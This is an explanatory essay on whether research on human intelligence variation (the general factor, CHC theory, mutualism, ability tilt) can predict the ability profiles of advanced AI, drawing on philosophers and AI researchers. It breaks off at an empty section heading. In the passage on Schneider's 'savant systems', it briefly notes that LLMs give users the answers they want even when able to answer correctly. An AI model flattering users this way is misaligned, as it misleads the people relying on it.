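# Would advanced AI vary in its abilities as people do? How far human intelligence can guide predictions about artificial minds

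## What it means for minds to vary, and how human minds do

People differ in general mental ability, and each person is better at some kinds of thinking than at others. Psychologists have measured both kinds of variation for more than a century. Researchers and forecasters now ask whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds capable people across most intellectual work, would vary in the same ways.

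Could an AI reason brilliantly but rarely have an original idea, as some people do? Could two AI systems be equally able overall while one is gifted at mathematics and the other at language, as two people can be? Anyone trying to predict what AI systems will be useful for, or dangerous at, needs some answer to these questions, because early knowledge of a system is usually partial. A forecaster may be fairly sure that a future system will prove hard theorems but still have to guess whether it will plan experiments well or persuade a jury.

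### Level, profile and two kinds of variation

Variation within a mind is how much the abilities of one person or AI system differ from each other, as in the brilliant reasoner without ideas. Variation between minds is how much people, or AI systems, differ from one another, as the mathematician and the linguist do. Minds can differ in level, which is how able each is overall, or in cognitive profile, which is the pattern of strengths and weaknesses across abilities. If Anna scores 130 in mathematics and 110 in verbal reasoning, and Ben scores 110 and 130, they have the same level but opposite profiles. Clara, who scores 145 and 125, has Anna's profile at a higher level.

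Variation within a mind and variation between minds do not imply each other. A thousand exact copies of a system that is strong at some tasks and weak at others would vary within each mind but not between them. Minds that are each equally good at every task could still differ greatly in overall level. The distinction matters because most of the evidence on humans comes from comparing people. A correlation between two abilities describes how they vary together across a population, so it would be undefined if all the minds were identical.

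### The positive manifold and the general factor

The founding work is *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) by the English psychologist Charles Spearman. He observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others, even when the tests looked quite different. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across a population, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. The correlations are moderate. They average about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of tests, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, according to the literature that Ilić and Gignac (2024) review in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*.

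From such a table of correlations, a statistician can extract a general factor, or g, the single dimension that accounts for most of what the scores share. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, estimate that g accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in test scores; Ilić and Gignac estimate 40 to 50%. Differences in method may explain part of the gap. If every pair among k tests correlates at r, the first principal component (the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance) accounts for a share of r + (1 − r)/k, which is 55% for ten tests correlating at 0.5. A model that excludes the variance specific to each test gives r itself, or 50%. Under either method, the share reflects how strongly the tests correlate and doesn't explain why they do.

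The pattern is one of the most robust in psychology. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites work in which independently built test batteries yielded general factors that correlated above 0.95. Ilić and Gignac list orangutans, dogs and deer among the other species in which researchers have reported the pattern. This is some evidence that it isn't unique to humans, but these animals are all mammals whose brains share a common plan, so they are weak evidence about what an artificial mind would be like.

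### The map of human abilities

The standard account of the abilities below g is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing, short-term memory and processing speed in the middle, and narrow skills such as knowing the meanings of words at the base. The number of abilities varies between versions of the theory. Ilić and Gignac give about 16 broad abilities, while *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* uses about eight and mentions more than 80 narrow ones.

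Two of the broad abilities, fluid and crystallized intelligence, come up often. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A typical test is Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Crystallized intelligence is accumulated knowledge and practised skill, usually measured with a vocabulary test. The two correlate, as all the broad abilities do, but a person can be much stronger in one than the other.

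Cattell, Horn and Carroll agreed less than the joint name suggests. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts that Richard Woodcock, a test author, brokered the name in 1999 for practical reasons, and compares the result to an arranged marriage. Horn thought g was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll defended g, arguing that it might reflect some biological property that affects how fast and efficiently a person processes information, but he conceded in print that it might be "merely a mathematical artifact". Cattell preferred several general capacities to one.

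### Is g a cause or a summary?

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares g with temperature and with an economic index. If you take a set of mediocre thermometers to many places, their readings will correlate because one real quantity, temperature, drives them all. An economic index also summarises many correlated figures, but no one thinks the index makes companies profitable. Similarly, g may be a real quantity that makes test scores correlate, or it may only summarise them.

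Spearman took the first view and thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Later candidates for the underlying quantity include processing speed, working memory and control of attention. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a century of research has produced no consensus on which of them it is. They also warn against the common mistake of inferring that each brain contains a single general-intelligence module because one factor can describe the differences between people.

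Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman, proposed in 1916 that g need not have a single cause. In his sampling theory, the mind has a large number of elementary processes, which he called bonds. Each test draws on a sample of them, and tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are three independent processes. Test A draws equally on the first and second, test B on the second and third, and test C on the first and third. Any two tests share one of their two processes, so they correlate at 0.5, and factor analysis finds a general factor even though no process contributes to all three tests.

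Conway and colleagues defend a modern version, process overlap theory, which identifies the processes that Thomson left unspecified. Some belong to a domain, such as spatial or verbal processing, and others to executive attention, the set of processes that keep a goal in mind and suppress distraction. Strength in one process can make up for weakness in another only within the same domain, so a person who lacks either spatial skill or attention will fail a test item that needs both. Executive attention therefore limits performance on many different tests without being a general ability. Critics of sampling have objected that some very narrow tests are strongly related to g, which is hard to explain if g comes from the breadth of what a test samples, and that brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the findings behind these objections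 are robust.

A further explanation, mutualism, starts from development. It first appeared in *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006), which borrows its mathematics from ecology, where species that benefit one another grow together. A larger vocabulary helps a child to reason, and better reasoning helps the child to work out what new words mean. The model gives each ability i the growth equation

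dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

where xᵢ is the current level of the ability, aᵢ its rate of growth, Kᵢ the ceiling it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ the help it gets from each other ability j. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so every ability ends at its own ceiling plus a contribution from the others. The ceilings may be entirely uncorrelated across people and the final scores will correlate all the same. With two abilities, ceilings of equal spread and a modest M of 0.25 in each direction, the final correlation is 0.47, about what real tests show. If all the interactions have the same strength, mutualism and a one-factor model imply exactly the same correlations, so no table of test scores could tell them apart.

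Data on how abilities grow might help distinguish between these explanations. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, researchers followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, testing 566 of them twice about a year and a half apart. Those with better vocabularies gained more in abstract reasoning, and the better reasoners gained more vocabulary. A mutualist model fitted these changes better than g theory did. Gilles Gignac reasoned that if abilities come to correlate by helping one another, g should be weak in small children and strengthen as they grow. His analysis of 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90, *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), found only a slight rise up to about age 10, and differences in the number of subtests given at each age may explain most or all of it. Gignac noted important limitations, and van der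 Maas and Kan have disputed his premise. The first study is the more direct test because it tracks the same people, but it covers only two abilities over a short period and doesn't rule out a common cause as well. Van der Maas and colleagues themselves accept that all three explanations may be partly true.

This dispute affects what we should expect from AI. If a single resource makes people good at everything, an AI with plenty of the equivalent resource should be good at everything too. If g comes from overlap, the outcome depends on whether an AI solves different problems with shared machinery, and it might divide the work quite differently from a brain. If mutualism is right, the outcome depends on the course of learning and whether getting better at one thing helps the system learn the next. Researchers including Ilić and Gignac have since reported general factors across AI systems,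 but finding a general factor isn't enough to tell which of these mechanisms produced it.

### How much room g leaves for talents

When abilities correlate only moderately, most people who are outstanding at one are merely good at another, so g does not mean that able people are able at everything. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.5, and a person is 3 standard deviations above average on one of them, a score that about one person in 740 reaches. On the other ability, such people will average 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, roughly the top 7%. Individuals scatter around this average with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87. If scores follow the normal curve, about 4% of these people will equal or beat their first score on the second ability, and another 4% will be below the population average on it. This pattern does not require a trade-off between the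 two abilities.

*Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults* (Buczylowska and Petermann, 2018) analysed the scores of 444 people on six tests of planning, verbal fluency, judgment and related skills, all taken on one occasion. The paper distinguishes this variation across tasks from variation in a person's performance on the same task over time. The gap between a person's best and worst result averaged about 2 standard deviations. After adjustment for age, the gap ranged from 0.47 to 5.20, and only 4% of participants had a gap of 1 or less.

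Those numbers are less dramatic than they look, because the six tests correlated at only 0.25 on average. Six normally distributed scores with that correlation have an expected gap of about 2.2 standard deviations between the highest and lowest. Some of the spread is also measurement error, and longer batteries produce wider gaps. Still, people with high averages also have uneven scores. In *Intraindividual neuropsychological test variability*, a study of 46 healthy people of high average intelligence, scores generally ranged from 2 standard deviations below a person's overall IQ to 1.5 above it.

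The best evidence on whether such differences in profile matter for what people go on to do comes from a long-running American project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, followed 2,409 people in the top 1% of ability who had taken the SAT, a college entrance exam meant for 17-year-olds, before they were 13. They added each person's mathematics and verbal scores to get a level, and subtracted verbal from mathematics to get a tilt. Level and tilt were almost unrelated in this sample (r = 0.02). More than 25 years later, the researchers looked up the participants' degrees, university posts, patents and books.

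The study found no significant difference in level between people who had succeeded in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and people who had succeeded in the humanities, but their tilt differed in every comparison. Park (2007), the master's thesis version of the study, reports gaps in tilt of 0.71 standard deviations for people whose highest degree was a bachelor's or master's, 0.63 for those with doctorates, 1.62 for tenure-track academics, and 1.67 between patent holders and writers of novels and other literary works. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a gap of 1.67 means that a randomly chosen patent holder would have been more mathematically tilted than a randomly chosen writer about 88% of the time. Future patent holders had averaged 626 in mathematics and 471 in verbal, while future writers had averaged 561 and 567.

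Tilt helped to predict the field in which someone would achieve a great deal, and level helped to predict whether they would do so at all. Those who earned doctorates or tenure-track posts in either field had scored well above the rest of the sample in overall ability.

The study has limits. Some of the groups were small (34 people had doctorates in the humanities), and everyone had been selected for high ability, although the top 1% covers more than a third of the whole range. A 12-year-old's tilt may also reflect what the child already liked to read and do. Wai (2005) reports that early abilities predict the kind of later achievement when researchers combine them with measures of preference. Two scores also leave out spatial ability, as Park notes, and much of what goes into original work. Kaufman (2013) found that creative achievement was associated with cognitive ability in the sciences,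 and with aesthetic and emotional engagement in the arts. But the study shows that two people of the same level of ability can have different gifts, and that the difference can show in what they produce decades later.

### Advanced AI and the lack of examples

The term "general intelligence" has different meanings in psychology and computing, which are easy to confuse. In psychology, it refers to correlations between abilities across a population. These can exist at every level of ability, so a population of quite weak minds could have a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac observe that in computing, artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to a level of ability. Krakauer quotes a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, based on CHC theory, which describes AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. "Advanced AI" also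 refers to a level. The term leaves open how even a system's abilities are, provided that they reach far enough across intellectual work, and how much such systems would differ from one another.

Psychologists learned what they know about human variation by testing large numbers of people. For most of the time people have discussed advanced AI, there were no such systems to test, so forecasters had to rely on evidence from human minds, theories about what capable thinking requires, or guesses about how engineers would build the systems. People disagree about whether today's systems count as examples of advanced AI, and so about whether forecasters now have something to test.

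People who disagree on this question differ mainly in which of these sources they trust. Some hold that human minds are a poor guide, because evolution and human upbringing produced the human pattern and no AI shares that history. Others expect capable minds to converge, because they think solving the same hard problems takes much the same abilities. Many people who work with current systems think an AI's abilities depend on its training, so it will be strong where its developers supplied data, practice and feedback, and weaker elsewhere. Still others think no forecast is warranted, since nobody has yet observed the kind of mind in question.

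## The case that human minds are a poor guide to artificial ones

### One brain design and many possible minds

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an influential version of this view in 2008, starting from genetics. His essay *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* argues that all people have nearly the same brain design. A complex organ needs many genes that work together. If gene B helps only animals that already have gene A, natural selection will hardly favour B until A is common. Suppose an organ needs six genes, and each occurs independently in 10% of the population. Only one individual in a million (0.1⁶) would have all six, and sexual reproduction would break up the set again in the next generation. Complex machinery therefore has to spread through a species gene by gene, and by the time it is sophisticated, every member has some version of it. Birds of the same species may differ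 in how smooth their feathers are, but they all have wings.

Yudkowsky concludes that people differ only by small variations on a shared design, and that even Einstein and a village idiot had very nearly the same kind of brain. He makes one exception, for differences between the sexes, but readers of the essay proposed others. Selection can preserve several forms of a species if each does well when rare and badly when common. A gene that depends on another can also spread when only a fifth of the population has that other gene, provided the first gene does no harm alone. These objections weaken the claim that all complex machinery is universal, but people would still be far more alike in design than a person and a computer program.

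Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, describes a space of all possible designs for minds. Every human who has ever lived fits into one tiny dot in that space, and "artificial intelligence" refers to everything outside the dot. The designs outside it may have nothing else in common, so the answer to most questions about what AIs are like depends on the design. People tend instead to ask about AIs as they would about the customs of a foreign tribe. If a mind involves a billion yes-or-no design choices, there are 2^1,000,000,000 possible minds, a number about 301 million digits long, and a claim about every possible mind is false if even one of them is an exception.

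If this is right, we can't assume that AI will share the human pattern of abilities. Psychologists found the positive manifold, the positive correlation among scores on different mental tests, in people who, on Yudkowsky's account, all have the same mental machinery. Perhaps the scores correlate because everyone relies on executive attention, or because vocabulary and reasoning strengthen each other during human childhood. In a mind without that machinery or childhood, abilities might correlate quite differently, or not at all.

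The argument has a gap, however, because it is about how similar minds are in design, and our question is about abilities. The future patent holders and future writers in Park's study had the same brain design by Yudkowsky's standard, yet their gifts differed enough to show in their careers. If small differences in design can produce large differences in ability, minds with very different designs might also have similar abilities. For example, mechanical and electronic calculators can both add, though they have almost no parts in common.

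### Possible minds and probable ones

Even if nearly all possible minds are unlike ours, the ones that people build may not be. A claim about every possible mind is risky, but a forecaster only needs to be right about the few that will exist. The argument so far also doesn't support the prediction that AI will be strange. If the answers to most questions about AI depend on its design, so does the answer to whether its abilities will be unusually uneven. Predicting strangeness requires the further assumption that an AI is likely to resemble the majority of possible minds, which amounts to treating its design as a random draw.

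Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, explain what is wrong with that step. They were writing about the goals of AI systems, not their abilities, but the mistake is the same. Their example is a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting a large set of numbers) trained on 992 worked problems to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair. Almost all the assignments that fit the 992 training answers are badly wrong about the rest. If training picked one of them at random, the network would almost never learn to add, but real networks do generalise to problems they haven't seen.

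Networks can represent bad solutions, but ordinary training finds good ones. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. These networks had settings quite close to those of the good networks produced by ordinary training.

The idea of a random mind also has a problem. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, an online post, illustrates it with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle involves a circle, an equilateral triangle whose corners touch it, and a straight line drawn across the circle at random. What is the chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle?

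- If you pick two random points on the circumference and join them, the chance is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line at right angles to it, the chance is 1/2.
- If you pick a random point inside the circle and make it the midpoint of the line, the chance is 1/4.

The question has no answer until someone specifies how to choose the line. Similarly, the share of possible minds that are human-like depends on whether you sample programs, wiring diagrams or patterns of ability.

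A commenter on the post replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any method of sampling, and one could say the same of human-like abilities. The post's author answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't hard for selection to produce legs reliably. The author accepted that counting provides some evidence, but said this evidence gets weaker the less the counting reflects how developers train AI systems. That seems right, since counting is a starting point for someone who knows nothing about how AI is made, and we already know a good deal about it.

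AI developers also select among possible designs. They start from designs they know how to train, use the data they have, much of it human writing, and keep the systems that do something people want, so they can reach only a small part of the space of possible designs. Suppose human-like minds make up a billionth of that space and developers can reach a trillionth. It would still be possible that all the designs they can reach are human-like, or that none are, and we can't tell which from the size of the whole space.

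### A narrow region far from the human one

The best reply is that the minds AI development can reach may span only a narrow range and still be very different from ours. This reply depends on how AI systems come to exist, rather than on counting possible minds. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also focuses on how they come to exist when he contrasts the optimization pressures on animals with those on language models.

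*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), gives the fullest recent statement of this case. They call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, and strange to the degree that it doesn't. A mind is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. Mateja Jamnik, an AI researcher interviewed in a University of Cambridge feature, gives an example of the difference. Asked for the area of a parallelogram, a person may picture cutting off one corner and moving it to the other side to make a rectangle, while a machine may get the same answer using calculus.

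Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI the strangest intelligence people have encountered. Even an octopus has to find food and a mate, as people do, whereas an AI system has no history of such needs, runs on different hardware and has the goals its makers gave it. They therefore expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. Even within one area, they expect it sometimes to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make.

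These are good reasons to expect artificial minds to work differently from ours internally, but weaker reasons to expect them to behave differently, which is what matters for predicting abilities. An octopus shares far more biology with us than a chatbot does, but the chatbot's behavior is in some ways more familiar. It can discuss a novel or correct a tax return because it learned from what people wrote.

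Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) for AI that far exceeds people in some respects and has serious deficits in others. Her main examples are large language models (LLMs), which developers train to predict text and then usually train further on tasks and human preferences. LLMs can write ten pages in seconds and draw on much of the internet. They also make up facts, give users the answers they want, reproduce biases in their data and sometimes behave erratically. Some of these are faults of conduct more than of ability, since a system could flatter its users and still be able to give the right answer. The list is also dated, because Schneider finished the paper in January 2025 and drew on models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

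Schneider's argument about the future doesn't depend on that list. She thinks AI may skip the stage many writers expect, in which it matches the abilities of a normal human before surpassing them. LLMs already surpass people at some things, so designers would have to make an LLM worse at those things to give it a human profile, and they have no reason to. This is a strong argument against an exactly human profile because it rests on the incentives of the people who build AI.

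An AI with a strange profile of abilities could still be better than people at everything. Suppose people score 60 on each of three tasks and an AI system scores 95, 80 and 65. Its profile is much more uneven than the human one, but it beats people on all three tasks. Schneider leaves this possibility open, while suggesting that AI might remain deficient in reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI has a different architecture. But a difference in architecture alone doesn't establish that, because a system with a different architecture could still outperform people at every task.

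The reply also gives up part of Yudkowsky's original argument. If developers can reach only a narrow region, the systems they build may have a lot in common, and there may be general truths about what AIs are like. Human minds would still be a poor guide to them, but existing AI systems could be a good one, so anyone who takes this position needs evidence from those systems. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated their case about the dangers of AI in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. They work in AI and so have a stake in the dispute, but the demand for evidence is fair.

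### Can one scale rank different minds?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject the idea that minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and this capacity is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. The possible goals and environments are very numerous, and a mind can do well in some and badly in others. To combine its results into one number, someone has to decide how to divide up the tasks and how much each should count.

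Suppose a person scores 60 each on proving theorems, translating documents and loading a dishwasher, while an AI system scores 95, 75 and 5 respectively. If the three tasks count equally, the person comes out ahead, 60 to about 58. If theorems count for half and the other two for a quarter each, the system comes out ahead, 67.5 to 60. A formula that heavily penalised very low scores would put the person ahead again. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that nothing in the nature of intelligence makes one of these formulas correct, and that most people would choose one that favours what humans happen to be good at. For example, we don't usually lower our own scores for being unable to detect electric fields in water.

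The argument doesn't apply to every comparison. If one mind beats another at every task, it comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted. And someone with a particular purpose has a reason to prefer certain weights. A law firm that wants to know how much of its work a system can do should weight each task by its share of that work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this, since they hold that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. The definition of advanced AI involves a human-centred choice of this kind.

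The weights also matter less when abilities correlate. Imagine two sets of n tests with no test in common, and suppose that every pair of tests correlates at r across the population. If all scores have the same spread, the totals on the two sets will correlate at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If each set has ten tests and the tests correlate with one another at 0.5, roughly as they do in humans, the two sets' total scores correlate at 0.91. The totals would rank people in much the same order even though they measure entirely different things. If the correlation between tests were 0.1, the totals would correlate at only 0.53, and if it were 0, they would be unrelated.

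This is a problem for part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case. They say that for any measure of general intelligence, another that is about equally plausible will give a very different result. They also rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans. For the tests psychologists normally use, the evidence contradicts both claims, because independently built test batteries yield almost the same general factor.

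People who think human minds are a poor guide to artificial ones have two replies to the evidence that human abilities correlate. The first is that conventional tests leave out much that takes intelligence, such as grasping objects with five fingers or responding to another person's emotions, and the correlations might be weaker if tests covered these. The better reply is that the correlations describe only one species. People who do mental arithmetic quickly and accurately tend to be good at other things too, but the same skill in a pocket calculator isn't a sign of any other ability. A scale that ranks people well may therefore not work for placing an AI among them.

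The correlations are also consistent with their claim that general intelligence isn't a single capacity, because scores can correlate without a common cause, as the dispute over g showed. But the correlations do challenge the claim that a single scale must lose most of the information. How much it loses depends on how strongly abilities correlate in the population being ranked, and researchers have begun to measure those correlations across AI systems.

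### Adversarial images and optical illusions

If an AI's abilities don't follow the human pattern, a single success or failure is harder to interpret. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss a well-known weakness of image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. An adversarial image has been altered so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier gets it wrong and might label a strawberry as a toy poodle.

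Critics have treated such errors as proof that classifiers don't understand what they are labelling. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, which looks convincing until someone visits the wrong part. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 indicated instead that the alterations change real features of the image, which people can't see but classifiers respond to consistently. On this account, the classifier uses a method that usually works but differs from ours.

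Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors with optical illusions. Two lines of equal length can look unequal to us because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after we have measured them. A mind without this weakness might find the mistake ridiculous, but it would be wrong to infer that people lack general intelligence. The philosophers conclude that an AI's general intelligence can't be ruled out by one bizarre failure or established by one excellent result, such as a high score on an IQ test.

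The first conclusion is sound, but only for isolated failures. A system that often fails at many kinds of task is less capable, however alien its methods are. And a weakness that barely reduces general intelligence can still make a system unsafe to use, particularly if other people can trigger it on purpose.

Human abilities correlate, so a single high score is useful evidence about a person's other abilities. We can make the same inference about an AI system only if we have measured such a correlation across AI systems like it. Otherwise, a high IQ score is mainly evidence that the system can do IQ tests.

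José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher also interviewed in the University of Cambridge feature, concludes that tests designed for people or animals don't suit new kinds of intelligence. He calls for universal tests, which would measure the same skill whether a human, a robot or an octopus takes them. These would let researchers compare very different minds on one skill at a time, but the results wouldn't determine how much each skill should count towards an overall score.

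## The case that capable minds will resemble one another

Minds with different designs can develop similar abilities, and there are three arguments for expecting this of AI. Hard problems may have so few good solutions that all capable minds find the same ones. The ability to learn may be general, so that a mind able to master one field can master others. And current AI systems learn from human writing, which may pass on human ways of thinking. Each argument supports a different kind of resemblance, so one can be wrong even if the others are right.

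### The scarcity of simple ideas

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people could converse with aliens because both would think in similar ways. All problem-solvers have limited time, space and materials, and their minds develop through a search that tries simple ideas before complicated ones. For some purposes, only one simple idea works and every alternative is vastly more complicated, so any such search will find that idea first. Minsky called this the sparseness principle.

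Minsky based this view partly on an experiment with Turing machines, theoretical computers that each follow a list of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow wrote out the possible lists one by one and looked at what the first few thousand machines did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all did a form of counting, repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky inferred that a developing mind would find counting long before it found any alternative.

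Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. If 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 must equal 0, and 4 plus 5 must equal 3. The resulting system has some uses in mathematics but is no good for counting objects.

Minsky suspected that the ideas of objects, causes and goals are just as hard to avoid. The features of a scene with 50 features can be grouped in 2^50 ways, about a quadrillion. A mind that didn't group features into objects would never see the same thing twice, so it couldn't learn from experience. Minsky also thought intelligent aliens would break hard problems into easier ones. He saw no way to prove this, but he knew of no other method as powerful.

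He called his arguments "very weak", and he expected sparseness to fail for complicated things, which can take many forms. An AI system will probably count the way we do, but there are many ways to design a bridge or negotiate a treaty. Minds also differ in their resources. People rely on rules of thumb partly because they can keep only a few things in mind at once, and a machine with a much larger memory may not need them.

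### Crows and apes

Convergent evolution, in which distantly related species independently evolve similar traits, as birds and bats did with wings, offers some evidence from biology. The best-known example involving intelligence is the comparison between apes and the crow family, which Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton made in *Science* in 2004. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, and birds lack the six-layered cortex that apes have. Yet chimpanzees strip twigs to fish for termites, and New Caledonian crows shape twigs into hooks to pull grubs out of wood. Scrub jays, also in the crow family, move their hidden food if another bird watched them hide it. Emery and Clayton argued that both groups had evolved flexible thinking about causes and the future, probably in response to similar problems of finding food and living with others.

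The similarity between crows and apes is good evidence that different brains can support similar abilities. It is weaker evidence about AI, because crows and apes both have nerve cells, bodies to feed and rivals to outwit, and an AI system has none of these. The comparison also has a selection effect, because people single out crows as intelligent for doing things that apes do. It leaves out any animals that solved their problems in ways we don't recognise as clever.

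The two groups also have different strengths. Clark's nutcracker, another member of the crow family, hides seeds in thousands of places and finds many of them months later, which few people could do without a map.

### One ability for many fields

The second argument starts from the difference between humans and other animals. Evolution took about a trillion bird-years to discover flight, as Minsky put it, while people needed only hundreds of person-years. Natural selection can't have prepared our ancestors specifically for aeronautics, organic chemistry or programming, since none of these existed. People must therefore learn them with abilities that work in many fields. If so, fields that look different must require many of the same skills, such as building a model of how something works, planning several steps ahead and correcting errors. An AI able to master one demanding field would then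 have most of the abilities it needs for the others.

The general ability in this argument is one that nearly all people have and chimpanzees lack. It is distinct from g, which describes differences among people.

In his 2014 post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong doubted that "general intelligence" names one thing. He pointed out that g shows only that people's abilities correlate, not that people are good at everything. For instance, we would be hopeless at predicting what a random complicated computer program will do. A commenter replied that this test is unfair because nothing with limited computing power could pass it.

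Armstrong's more important worry was that generality might be expensive. He imagined minds with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100, and measured a mind's power by multiplying the three scores. Suppose these three minds take equal effort to build:

| Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

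The specialist is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores penalises low ones. But the example also depends on the assumption that specialists combine badly. Armstrong supposes that joining a social specialist (100, 5, 5) to a spatial one (5, 100, 5) yields only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205. If the combined mind kept the better score on each ability, it would score (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000.

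The same commenter asked why, if specialists are so efficient, evolution hadn't produced specialised species for the many jobs that humans learn. Armstrong answered that minimal understanding and planning may achieve a lot, and that people became powerful largely by building on what earlier generations had learned. This answer concedes a lot to the commenter, because an AI system can also draw on that accumulated knowledge, so a modest general ability might let it achieve a lot too.

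In 2014, Armstrong pointed out that AI had made great progress in narrow areas and very little in general intelligence. The computers that had beaten people at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* could do little else. LLMs have since weakened this evidence, because a single one can translate, write programs and answer legal questions. However, it may have learned many separate skills from many examples, so its range alone doesn't prove that it has one general ability.

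Even if the argument is right, it supports predictions about how broad a mind's abilities will be more than about which abilities will be strongest, because two general learners can have different built-in machinery. Standing on two feet feels easy to us because we hardly notice the complex brain machinery it requires, but Minsky suggested that some aliens might find it astonishing. An AI that learned as generally as we do but lacked that machinery could find physics easier than walking.

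### Learning from the same world

The third argument applies to systems that learn from a source they share with us or with one another. LLMs, for example, first learn by predicting human text. In *Have humans lost their analogical edge?* (2025), the psychologist Holyoak suggests that a network can predict text efficiently by inferring the regularities that governed how people wrote it. The network may then acquire concepts close to ours, which Holyoak calls a kind of convergent evolution by machines.

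A bolder version of the argument holds that the shared source is the world itself, whatever form the data take. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents an input as a list of numbers, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, because images and sentences are like different shadows of the same things.

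Huh and colleagues give three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible representations. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which is a machine-learning counterpart to Minsky's argument.

They also show mathematically how convergence could happen in an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together. With enough data, the similarity S between the representations of a and b approaches

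S(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together, P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities, and c is a constant. If each occurs in 10% of scenes and both occur in 5%, they appear together five times as often as chance would predict, and S is log 5 + c. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and one sentence, the probabilities are the same for images as for text, so both kinds of network learn the same similarities. Real data don't match up so neatly. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", to take an example from the paper.

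Huh and colleagues tested the idea on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each paired with its caption. For each pair, they found the pictures that a vision model treated as most similar to the picture and the captions that a language model treated as most similar to the caption. They then measured how far the two sets of neighbours overlapped. Better language models had more overlap with vision models. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, while chance would give about 0.01. They leave open whether this counts as strong alignment.

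### Later tests of the Platonic hypothesis

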